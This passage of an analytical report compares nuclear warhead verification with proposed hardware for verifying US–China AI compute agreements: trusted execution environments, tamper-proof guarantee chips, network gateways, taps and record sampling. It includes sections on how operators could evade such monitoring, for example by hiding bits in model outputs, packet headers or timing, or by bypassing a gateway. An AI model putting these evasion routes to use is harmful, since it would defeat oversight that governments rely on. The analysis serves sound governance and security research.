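*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the earlier barriers and finds that most were more complicated than their designers had intended. One American system used five computers, and another ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser built their own barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor that powered many early home computers.

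The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, while a current processor has billions. It can do so little that hidden functions would be extremely difficult to fit in. Its makers could not plausibly have planned to sabotage an instrument nobody had thought of. Hobbyists have since photographed the chip, worked out its whole circuit and built a larger copy from separate transistors, so its design is unusually well understood.

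The prototype was an Apple IIe computer with two purpose-built circuit cards and an ordinary gamma-ray detector. It recorded 262,144 gamma rays per measurement, which would take two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection, and sorted them into 12 broad energy ranges. It then scored how far the object differed from the template:

score = sum of (M − T)² ÷ T over the 12 ranges

M is the object's count in one range, and T is the template's count in the same range. If T is 10,000 and M is 10,100, that range adds 1 to the score, which is about what chance alone would produce. If M is 10,500, the range adds 25.

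Kütt and Glaser used a small cobalt source as the genuine object and the same source with a little caesium added as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. The computer was evidently powerful enough to tell the objects apart. But the experiment used weak laboratory sources, so it did not show how well the instrument would recognise a fake warhead.

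It also did not settle whether two governments would trust the machine. Someone would have to prove that the chip was a genuine old 6502. Kütt and Glaser planned to explore X-ray microscopy and tests of the parts' age for this. One of the new cards contained a commercial power module, which Kütt and Glaser thought they could replace with simpler parts. The template also needed safe storage, perhaps on punched cards. Kowitt and colleagues add that an old computer still runs software, which both sides would have to authenticate.

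### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

An information barrier collects secret data that it must then protect. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording those data. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, the mathematical technique that some designers hope to use for AI verification.

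Their method sends a beam of neutrons through the warhead to a set of detectors on the other side. Each detector is a tube of gel containing tiny droplets, and a neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles remain, so a tube can add up several exposures without electronics.

Before the inspection, the host privately loads the tubes with a negative image of the genuine warhead by exposing them to neutrons. Suppose the parties have agreed on a total of 1,200 bubbles per tube, and the genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700 at one position. The host preloads that tube with 500. When a genuine warhead is in the beam, every tube ends up with about 1,200. The inspector already knew that number, so they learn nothing about the design. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to make 900 bubbles at that position, the tube ends up with 1,400 and the inspector notices.

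A dishonest host could preload the tubes with the negative of its fake. The host therefore has to provide two sets of tubes, and the inspector decides at random which to use on the test item and which on a reference warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine. If one set matches the fake, the host has an even chance that the inspector uses it on the fake. Otherwise both images come out wrong and may reveal something about the genuine warhead, which further discourages cheating. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

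The 2014 results were calculations, but Philippe, Goldston and colleagues later tested the method on blocks of aluminium and steel, using a row of seven tubes, in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). When the test object matched the reference, the bubble counts varied around the agreed total no more than chance would explain. Three of the four fakes were unmistakable. In the fourth, an aluminium cube had replaced a steel one, and a genuine object would produce counts that odd only 1.3 per cent of the time. Philippe and colleagues suggested a stricter test or repeated measurements for differences that small.

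They also calculated how often a host could get away with cheating in one round. If there are n items, including one genuine reference, and b is the chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed, the host escapes with a chance of at most:

1/n + b(1 − 1/n)

With ten items and b at 10 per cent, this is 19 per cent, even if the other nine items are all fakes. Running more rounds reduces it.

The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. Even a perfected version would require some trust from both sides. The inspector has to be sure that the reference warhead is genuine and has to trust everyone who has handled it. The host has to preload the tubes accurately, because errors may reveal part of the design. It also has to prevent the inspector from measuring anything except the bubbles. Each side monitors the neutron source with its own equipment, so they do not need a source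 that both trust.

Kowitt and colleagues combined physical concealment with very simple electronics. Uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, strongly absorbs neutrons of certain energies. Slower neutrons arrive later, so a circuit can select an energy by counting only during a brief interval. Their circuit counted neutrons at one energy that uranium-235 absorbs and one that it does not, and the inspector saw only those two totals. They also placed a uranium foil in the beam, as Engel and Danagoulian (2019) had proposed in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. The host keeps the foil's thickness secret, so the inspector can compare two objects measured behind it but cannot work out what either contains.

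The circuit has no software and about 500 parts, all large enough to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal from the detector. The ratio of the two totals was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. The difference was six times the measurement uncertainty.

This was an easy test because thin uranium plates are much simpler than a warhead and the two materials were at opposite extremes. Kowitt and colleagues have not yet tried plutonium or fakes that differ in shape. They acknowledge that someone could substitute a bad part during manufacture or shipping, and that the detector, power supply and cables would also need checking.

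### Untrusted equipment or no treaty that needed it

Governments may have left these devices out of treaties because they never trusted them enough. Kütt and Glaser argue that for a barrier to succeed, the host must trust it enough to allow its use on classified items and the inspector must have high confidence in the result, and that after thirty years of work no barrier had met both conditions. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) likewise says that fear of leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years. Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, cites this record as a reason to design AI network taps that need no mutually trusted chips.

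Engineers proposing a new device have an incentive to stress the failures of old ones, so negotiators' choices are better evidence. In the Trilateral Initiative, negotiators avoided identifying warheads partly because authenticating the templates was too hard. Under New START, they allowed only simple neutron counts, which Vavrek and colleagues attribute to concerns about information security. In both cases, doubts about what equipment could safely do limited what governments tried to verify.

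The other explanation is that governments never agreed to a treaty that needed an information barrier. The best evidence is how the Trilateral Initiative ended. Its working group reported in 2002 that it had "found no technical problem" that would stop the IAEA from monitoring the material. The parties had essentially agreed on how to begin at one storage site in each country, and a model legal agreement was finished or nearly finished. But the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that included the project, and Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. The two governments declared the initiative a success and closed it.

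However, the working group was judging its own project, and its finding was about plutonium, not about identifying warheads. Mayhew says the parties were still debating equipment authentication when the initiative ended, and still disagreed about cost and about when material would count as permanently removed from weapons. He thinks they could probably have resolved these issues with more time.

Later events also suggest that equipment was not the only obstacle. By 2010 the AVNG had satisfied Russian security officials, but the two governments did not revive the initiative. That year they signed New START, which covered only deployed weapons and did not need such a device. If distrust of the equipment had been the main obstacle, we might expect a successful test to have led at least to talks about the remaining step, authentication by the IAEA.

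The two explanations are hard to separate completely. Negotiators may have avoided limits on warheads because they could not verify them, just as they chose to limit silos in 1972 because satellites could count them. In that case, the lack of trusted equipment helps explain the lack of a treaty. Mayhew describes how this can become a cycle in which nobody develops the equipment without political interest, and when interest returns, it may fade before the engineers have finished. The Trilateral Initiative took six years, and both presidents who began it had left office by the time it ended.

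Politics better explains why the Trilateral Initiative stopped, while distrust of equipment helps explain why it aimed only to confirm plutonium. Neither explanation has been tested directly for warheads themselves, because no state has yet tried to verify their dismantlement under an agreement with another. Even if one did, some doubt would remain. Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* points out that an inspector may be unable to prove a warhead genuine without opening it, which no host would allow.

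## Which parts must be trusted in AI verification

Designers of AI verification can ask both sides to trust one very secure device, or they can use several less trusted devices and check them against one another. The second option is possible because computers can copy data exactly, so each government can process the same data on its own machine and the two can compare results. Inspectors cannot copy a warhead, so in warhead inspections both governments have to rely on whatever instrument measures it.

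### Chains and cross-checks

Suppose a scheme has ten trusted components, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of compromise. If any one compromised component can defeat the scheme, its chance of failure is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. If three components instead do the same job and compare results, a false result gets through only when all three are compromised, which has a probability of 0.02³, or 0.0008 per cent.

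The 2 per cent figure is invented, and nobody could measure the real one for a secret attack. The second calculation also depends heavily on the three components being independent, but they may contain chips from the same factory or run the same software library. If a quarter of each component's risk comes from a shared supplier, one act of sabotage has a 0.5 per cent chance of compromising all three. The chance of failure is then just over 0.5 per cent, about 600 times the earlier result, and adding a fourth component from the same supplier would barely reduce it.

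Components from rival governments should be more independent than those from two companies in one country. But Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that no single state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. An American and a Chinese processor may therefore still have been made with the same kind of machine.

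Having computers check each other's results does less for secrecy than for accuracy. If three computers all handle the prover's secret data and each can send messages out, one bad computer is enough to leak the data. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being bad, the chance that at least one is bad is 5.9 per cent. A scheme that adds computers to catch false results therefore has to control what each of them can send.

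### Trusted execution environments

Trusted execution environments in commercial chips depend on one chain of trust. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key. When the chip starts up, it hashes each piece of software it loads and signs the result with a key that traces back to that secret key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

Anyone who holds these keys, or can certify new ones, can sign a statement that a chip ran certain software when no chip did. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept, because a few companies such as AMD, Intel and Nvidia create and certify the keys. In the running example, the United States might accept an Nvidia certificate from a Chinese data centre. If the operator switched to Chinese chips, American officials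 would have to trust a Chinese manufacturer's keys. Chinese officials have the same difficulty with American chips.

Trusted execution environments are also vulnerable to physical attack, because engineers designed them mainly to keep out malicious software and dishonest administrators. A state that runs a data centre can open the servers and attach equipment to the wires between processor and memory. Researchers have also extracted secrets using software alone. The Spectre and Foreshadow attacks exploited shortcuts that processors use to run faster, and Plundervolt altered a processor's voltage to cause errors that revealed keys.

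A chip's report can be accurate and still mislead, because it covers only what the chip measured. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited a WhatsApp system of this kind, it stressed that unmeasured settings could change how the software behaved. The operator could also run a second protected environment on the same machine without disclosing it. Gloria Z considers a site with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator diverted 1 per cent of that capacity, it would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, in just under four months.

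The main argument for these environments is commercial. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use them to show customers that the company cannot read their data, so companies already have a reason to fix the flaws. An auditor could ask for the same signed statement that a customer's device receives. Gloria Z thinks that years of attack testing and openly published chip designs, such as OpenTitan, could deal with most of the weaknesses, but that it is still unsettled who should create the keys. Commercial demand may also not make the technology secure enough for verification, because a company gains little from making its product withstand a hostile government.

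### Added guarantee hardware

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a verification device called a flexHEG. Each AI chip, or a small group of them, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the keys used to sign statements. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

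The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records into a single signed statement. A Chinese operator could then show that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the exact figure. This is almost exactly what the verifier needs for a rule about declaring large runs.

The design reduces the number of companies the two governments must trust, but both would still rely on the same processor, enclosure and software. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processor needs a reliable clock for any rule that depends on time, and should resist attacks that get through the enclosure.

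Petrie and colleagues want to publish the whole design so that anyone can examine it. Publication may not be enough, because an expert can hide a weakness in a published design. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two published encryption standards. They suggest that rival states design the device together and justify every choice to each other, especially for the enclosure, since physical security is a less developed science than cryptography.

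The states would then have to make sure that the factory built what they had designed. Aarne and Petrie propose placing observers from each bloc in the factory, sending chips to randomly chosen testing sites and examining about one finished device in a thousand in great detail. The chance that a batch of n altered devices includes at least one that the inspectors examine is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Random sampling protects the verifier from large-scale cheating much better than it protects the prover from theft. If inspectors check one device in every 1,000, the chance that their sample includes at least one altered device is 63 per cent when 1,000 have been altered, 10 per cent when 100 have, and 0.1 per cent when only one has. A government planning a large secret training run would need to alter many devices and would risk discovery, but a spy trying to steal a model might need to alter only one.

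The inspectors also have to recognise an altered device when they examine it. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of chip verification by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary. A saboteur could hide a function in a circuit block that the designer bought from another company, swap one piece of silicon for another during packaging, or change the impurities that control how a transistor behaves without altering its visible layout. Nobody can patch such changes once the chip is in use.

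That conclusion doesn't rule out combining techniques. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, a saboteur would have to deceive the factory observers, steer the altered chips to a compromised testing site and escape the final examination. If those safeguards are independent, the chance of defeating all three is lower than the chance of defeating any one. Aarne and Petrie think even an imperfect version would make the factory a less attractive target than other parts of the system. This is plausible, but nobody has tried the plan on a chip that two rival governments both had to accept.

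If the two sides cannot agree on one design, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would cross-check them, releasing data only when their outputs matched. Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other. In one version, though, the device locks whenever the outputs differ, so either bloc could stop the other's chips by making its own processor produce a different output.

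### A gateway without a shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues leave the AI chips unchanged and put a gateway on the connections between the data centre and the outside world. Trust depends on what the gateway does to each packet of data and which side can check each step.

**Interception.** Equipment at the edge of the data centre decrypts customers' requests and passes them to the gateway, and replies take the same route in reverse. The gateway sends out a fresh copy of each packet it receives, which removes any message hidden in physical properties of the light that carried the original, such as its polarisation.

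**Cleaning the headers.** Each packet has a header containing the addresses and other details needed to deliver it. The sender can choose some of these details freely and use them as a code. For example, choosing port 5000 or port 5001 for a connection conveys one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway replaces such choices with its own values and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, because an operator could signal by varying the gaps between them.

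Some of the gateway's replacement values must be unpredictable so that an outsider can't hijack the connection. If one government picked them, it could hide messages in them, so each government's device generates a number and commits to it before the other's is revealed. The devices then reveal the numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. As long as one side chooses its number randomly, the other cannot predict or steer the result. The devices prepare these values in advance, and each side watches the gateway's output to confirm that it uses them in the right order.

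The verifier relies on a processor that hashes the contents of the packets in agreed groups. The prover has to make sure the groups are large enough that the verifier can't guess their contents. AI models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and typically choose from about 200,000 of them. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip working for a month could guess up to about seven tokens of ordinary text. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this kind of guessing.

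The hashes leave on the split fibre described earlier, so the prover can check that the verifier receives nothing else. The verifier's processor might still hide a message in the timing of its signals, so a device controlled by the prover receives the hashes and sends them on at regular intervals. Another splitter gives the verifier's processor a copy of what the device sent, so it can detect any changes the prover made.

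Both sides need to trust only the optical parts. A bad processor could still interrupt the system, but it could not secretly change the hashes or send out the prover's data unless it also defeated the other side's checks. Cankaya and colleagues add that openly designed chips with monitored supply chains would make the gateway even safer, so their approach does not rule out guarantee hardware.

One proposal is to build the gateway from reconfigurable chips, whose circuits the buyer sets after manufacture. A saboteur at the factory would find it hard to prepare an attack on a circuit that does not exist yet. A similar argument has been made for using a 1970s processor in a warhead detector, but reconfigurable chips, unlike that processor, are fast enough for a data centre. The German stock exchange already uses devices of this kind to record trading traffic.

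### What the gateway still takes on trust

Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the whole device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans headers at 100 gigabits a second, so the difficulty is more likely to be combining the parts and defending them against a capable attacker.

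The gateway also cannot remove hidden data from the AI model's answers, because changing the answers would change the service. If the verifier tolerates small rounding differences when it repeats a computation, the operator can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to 40 megabits a second. At that rate, an outside accomplice could collect a stolen or undeclared one-terabyte model in less than three days.

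That is a worst case, which assumes that every chip serves customers and the operator controls every answer. Repeating computations exactly would close most of the gap, and Cankaya and colleagues cite software from the Chinese company DeepSeek that is meant to make this possible with little loss of speed. An operator that disguised messages as hardware failures could send only about 1,000 bits a day.

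Physical guarding matters more than any of these calculations, because the gateway is useless if data can leave another way. The operator controls the building and might communicate with its machines by radio, through the power supply or through changes in temperature. Cankaya and colleagues compare this to an insider who wants to help an attacker. They leave the solution to others, so the scheme still depends on guards, cameras and inspections that both governments accept.

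The evaluation environment is another difficult part, because repeating computations requires fast AI chips and a lot of software. The two governments' computers may well share chips or code, so the assumption that they are independent is weakest here. One precaution is to give a fast, untrusted chip the inputs to a computation but not the operator's claimed result. The chip then cannot copy that result, and a much simpler computer can compare the chip's answer with the operator's.

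Critics have also objected that the gateway cannot help with data centres that the verifier does not know about. If a government and its companies can build one in secret, the two sides need at least a chip-tracking system that they both trust. Cankaya accepts this and thinks the solutions are more political than technical. The same objection applies to trusted execution environments and flexHEGs, because a government could use chips that have neither.

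| Design | What the prover must trust | What the verifier must trust | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environments in commercial chips | That the manufacturer has not built in a way to leak data or stop the chip | The manufacturer's keys, design and factory, and the chip's resistance to physical attack | In commercial use against weaker attackers |
| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor, enclosure, factory and software updates | The same parts | A design that draws on some existing components |
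| Gateway | Its own processors, the optical parts, the guards and the seal on the evaluation environment | Its own processors, the optical parts, the guards and the count of all chips | A design on paper; similar parts are in use elsewhere |

The gateway is the most promising of the three for a first agreement between the United States and China, because neither government would have to accept a processor that its rival could have altered. It moves much of the trust from chips to people and buildings. A government that would rather accept a sealed device than foreign guards might still prefer a flexHEG.

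### How China read an American chip

A dispute over Nvidia's H20 gives some evidence of how a government reacts to security features in a rival's hardware. Nvidia made the H20, a less powerful AI chip, for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to stop companies from smuggling more advanced chips into China. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location checks on chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

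On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. The regulator mentioned American calls for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer argued publicly that backdoors and "kill switches" would help hackers and damage trust in American technology.

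A location check need not reveal much. In the method Transformer describes, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip returns a reply signed with its key. The server measures the round-trip time. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up.

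A buyer cannot easily confirm that the chip does nothing else. When China's regulator summoned Nvidia, it published no technical evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia could not prove that there was none, because modern chips are hard to verify. China also wants to rely less on American chips, so it may have had commercial motives for raising the issue. It was objecting to a product sold under its rival's export rules, not to equipment that both countries had agreed to use. The dispute is therefore fairly good evidence that Beijing would distrust an American chip as a verifier, but weak evidence of how it would view a jointly designed device.

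American policy has since moved towards tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That article reported that this version did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, but Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a congressional press release, said the bill would require location verification. The accounts may differ because the bill let companies count some of their existing security practices.

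The act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By November 2026 it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The last committee chairman who needed to approve it did so on 3 December. A Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was scheduled for the same day, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Congress must still pass the defence bill before the act becomes law.

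Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but it now says that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for American government audits. Tracking software that a customer knowingly installs is not a backdoor, so this requirement does not contradict Nvidia's denial that the H20 has a backdoor. But a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that what an American chip reports, and to whom, may change after the sale.

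How flexHEGs are introduced could make this suspicion worse. Petrie and colleagues expect export controls to be one of the main reasons the components get built, and Aarne and Petrie think checking exported chips may be among their earliest uses. If so, China would first encounter the technology as a tool for enforcing American restrictions, and only later as a neutral device for verifying an agreement.

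### Why remote disabling makes checking harder to accept

A flexHEG could enforce limits as well as report violations. It could stop a chip from training a model above an agreed size, or from running at all unless someone renews its licence. These limits would also apply to chips that smugglers had stolen, whereas a device that only checks for violations is of little use once its owner stops cooperating.

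A device that can stop the prover's chips poses a much greater risk to the prover than one that only checks them. A compromised checking device might leak secrets or send a false report, but a compromised switch could shut down a country's data centres during a crisis. In the acceptance sum set out earlier, with a loss of 20 from a compromised component, a government would refuse filtered monitoring if the chance of compromise exceeded 12 per cent. If a switch raised that loss to 100, the threshold would fall to 2.4 per cent.

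Aarne and Petrie consider an agreement in which every chip enforces the agreed rules. If one state secretly found a way around those rules, it could remove the restrictions from its own chips while its rival's remained restricted. It could also refuse to sign any change to the rules, which would keep the rival bound by them. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such a one-sided failure could make this kind of agreement unacceptable to many important states.

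They use a simple model of an AI race to compare the options. Say that winning the race is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance of power, that losing it is worth nothing, and that any race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe that is also worth nothing. Breaking the agreement then pays only if:

1.5 × 0.9 × p > 1

Here p is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins the race, so it has to be above 74 per cent. If the chips only check compliance, the other state can resume racing as soon as it detects the violation, which keeps p low. If the chips also enforce the agreement, that state must first find a way to unlock them, so p rises. The result of the comparison would be different if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, because the other state could not respond in time. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find such a rapid advantage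 especially plausible.

Several safeguards could make enforcement more acceptable. A licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so that no government could shut it down alone. The device could also always allow small computations, as well as any model the parties had already approved. These measures lower the risk of abuse, but they depend on the same processor and software that the prover was worried about.

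Leaving out the enforcement rules may not remove the off switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might require a software update about every three months and block the chip if it does not arrive. Whoever signs the updates could then stop the chips by not signing one. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the signing states extend an existing update, which prevents one state from stopping the others' chips but offers little protection when there are only two states. A device meant only for checking could instead leave the chip running and stop issuing valid statements when its software is out of date. The verifier would notice the missing statements and could ask for an explanation.

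The gateway raises a milder version of the same problem. All of a data centre's outside traffic passes through it, so that traffic would stop if the gateway failed. The operator could reconnect the cables around it within hours, but the data centre would then run unmonitored. An agreement would need to settle in advance how long that could last and what the operator would have to show afterwards.

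## How many sites, devices and records a scheme must cover

A gateway may make one data centre verifiable, but an agreement between the United States and China would have to cover every site where either country could break the rule. Each extra site brings more foreign visitors, more equipment and more chances of a dispute. Designers hope to keep a scheme small by including only the biggest data centres, tapping only their links to the outside and checking only a random sample of their records. Sampling is the soundest of these limits, and including only the biggest data centres is the most doubtful.

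### From single reactors to whole countries

The IAEA began with a narrow task. Its statute required it to ensure, as far as it could, that nuclear assistance it supplied or supervised did not further any military purpose (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). According to an IAEA article, early safeguards covered individual installations or specific quantities of material, mostly ones that a state had received from abroad, so a country could have one reactor under safeguards and another that was never inspected.

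The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, extended safeguards to all nuclear material in the peaceful activities of member states without nuclear weapons. Several industrial states worried that this would burden their nuclear companies and expose trade secrets. Von Baeckmann, an IAEA adviser, recalls in *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* that these states feared losing ground to competitors in nuclear-armed states, which the treaty did not require to accept safeguards.

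As part of the answer, the IAEA based the new system on checking the flow of material at certain "strategic points". An inspector might measure the uranium entering a fuel factory and the fuel leaving it. The amount entering should equal the amount leaving plus the amount that stays behind, so inspectors can detect a large shortfall without studying the manufacturing process.

The nuclear-armed states also offered to accept some safeguards. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson promised to open American nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer two days later. France and the Soviet Union eventually signed agreements too. Von Baeckmann thinks the offers helped persuade other states, but the offers led to few inspections. In 1986 the IAEA inspected nine facilities in the four countries, using about 900 of its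 roughly 8,300 inspector-days. The four could also withdraw material from safeguards simply by giving notice.

The system set out in the 1971 document INFCIRC 153 accounted for declared nuclear material, but this could not show that a state had no other material. When Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor in 1981, people questioned whether inspectors would have detected misuse of the reactor in time, according to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997). After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had pursued nuclear weapons in secret while the IAEA was checking its declared material. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) dates the groundwork for reform to 1991–96. The resulting Additional Protocol gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places outside declared facilities. On such visits in 2019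 and 2020, the IAEA found particles of man-made uranium at three undeclared locations in Iran.

The IAEA now looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared work at declared sites and undeclared activity anywhere in the country, as its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024) sets out. Baker and colleagues adapted this three-part division for AI.

In 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 visits to more than 1,400 facilities and other locations in 190 states, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. The IAEA counted over 1,300 such places in 2024. Each place gets only about two visits a year on average, so the IAEA relies on equipment for much of the monitoring between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000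 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container.

An international body can evidently cover well over a thousand sites. But most of that effort has gone to states without nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects civil nuclear plants in the United States and China, which have the largest AI programmes, by voluntary agreement. The number of sites covered is therefore weak evidence that these two countries would accept inspections on this scale in their own data centres.

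### How a threshold keeps small users out

No international body keeps an equivalent list of AI data centres. The number a scheme must cover depends on its threshold. Suppose a rule applies to any training run above a set number of operations, each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and a cheater is willing to spend 90 days on the run. The table shows how many chips the cheater would need and how much power they would draw, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling.

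| Threshold (operations) | Chips needed for 90 days | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 128,600 | 180 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 12,860 | 18 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 1,286 | 1.8 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 129 | 0.18 megawatts |

At the highest threshold, a scheme would cover very large sites and perhaps groups of smaller ones working together. Cost alone keeps the number of very large sites down. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that xAI's Colossus 1 cost about $9.3 billion. At that price, 1,400 such sites would cost $13 trillion, so a scheme limited to very large sites would have far fewer places to visit than the IAEA does.

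A low threshold can extend a scheme beyond large AI developers. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². It would also ban groups of more than 16 chips like Nvidia's H100 outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule could reach universities and ordinary companies. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations but only a week to reach 10²². The chip limit therefore makes the ban on larger training runs hard to evade but does much less to enforce the approval requirement for smaller ones.

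Exempting small users can also make it harder to detect violations. The IAEA allows states with little or no nuclear material to sign an agreement with fewer obligations. The original version of that agreement restricts the agency so much that it can draw no conclusion about the states that still use it, as the European Union complains in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). There were 11 such states at the end of 2025. An AI agreement that exempted small data centres would still need a way to confirm that they were small.

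### Taps at the edge or between the chips

The cables that leave a data centre are the closest thing it has to a strategic point. If the site is otherwise sealed, every instruction to the chips and every result must pass through them. Engineers call the data on these cables north-south traffic. It is far lighter than east-west traffic, which runs between machines inside the building.

Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 Nvidia chips sends out less than one gigabit a second when answering customers' requests, which a cheap network card could monitor. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips would send out about 600 gigabits a second. Even if the real traffic were 100 times heavier, Cankaya thinks that roughly 300 transceivers (which convert light into electrical signals and back) and 150 processors could handle it.

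To tap the links between units, the verifier would have to split about 256 optical fibres for every 256 chips, or some 200,000 fibres at the same site. The links from each unit can carry about 205 terabits a second, which is too much to store in full. Cankaya suggests fitting a splitter to every fibre and using an optical switch to connect one randomly chosen fibre at a time to a recorder. This might capture 0.01 per cent of the traffic, but the operator could not predict which part. A single captured block of numbers is usually distinctive enough to identify the computation that produced it.

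Monitoring only the edge of a data centre's network takes fewer taps but leaves a large gap in coverage. A data centre can run a secret job for months without any matching change in its outside traffic, whereas uranium that goes missing inside a factory leaves a difference between what enters and what leaves. Cankaya and colleagues accept that edge taps do not directly prevent secret work and only make it hard to get the results out.

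That gives more protection against moving a model out than against sending out its answers. By Cankaya's rough estimate, an operator could still smuggle out about 100 bits a second through a well-protected edge. At that rate a one-terabyte model would take more than 2,500 years to send, so a developer could not train a model in secret and then move it elsewhere. But 100 bits a second is about a megabyte a day, the length of a long novel, so the operator could keep the secret model inside, query it and send out the answers. Cankaya considers the capacity of this hidden channel the most important unknown in deciding whether edge taps are enough, and nobody has measured it at a real site.

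Taps between units would only partly close the gap. Many new machines connect the chips within a rack by copper cable, which a simple optical splitter cannot tap. Google connects more than 9,000 of its own chips in a single group, so a large training run could finish without sending any data through a tap placed between groups. Cankaya's second choice for placing taps, after the edge, is the network that connects the chips to storage. Taps there could record hashes showing which models the chips loaded, which data they read and when they saved their progress. These records would be useful evidence for checking a rule about training, and collecting them takes fewer devices than tapping every link between chips.

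### How many records to check

If a share p of the taps' records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a share p of the records is false, each check misses with probability 1 − p, and all k checks miss with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks and 0.1 per cent of records false, that probability is about 4 per cent, which leaves the 96 per cent chance mentioned earlier of finding at least one false record. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so the same number of checks is enough for a million records or a million billion.

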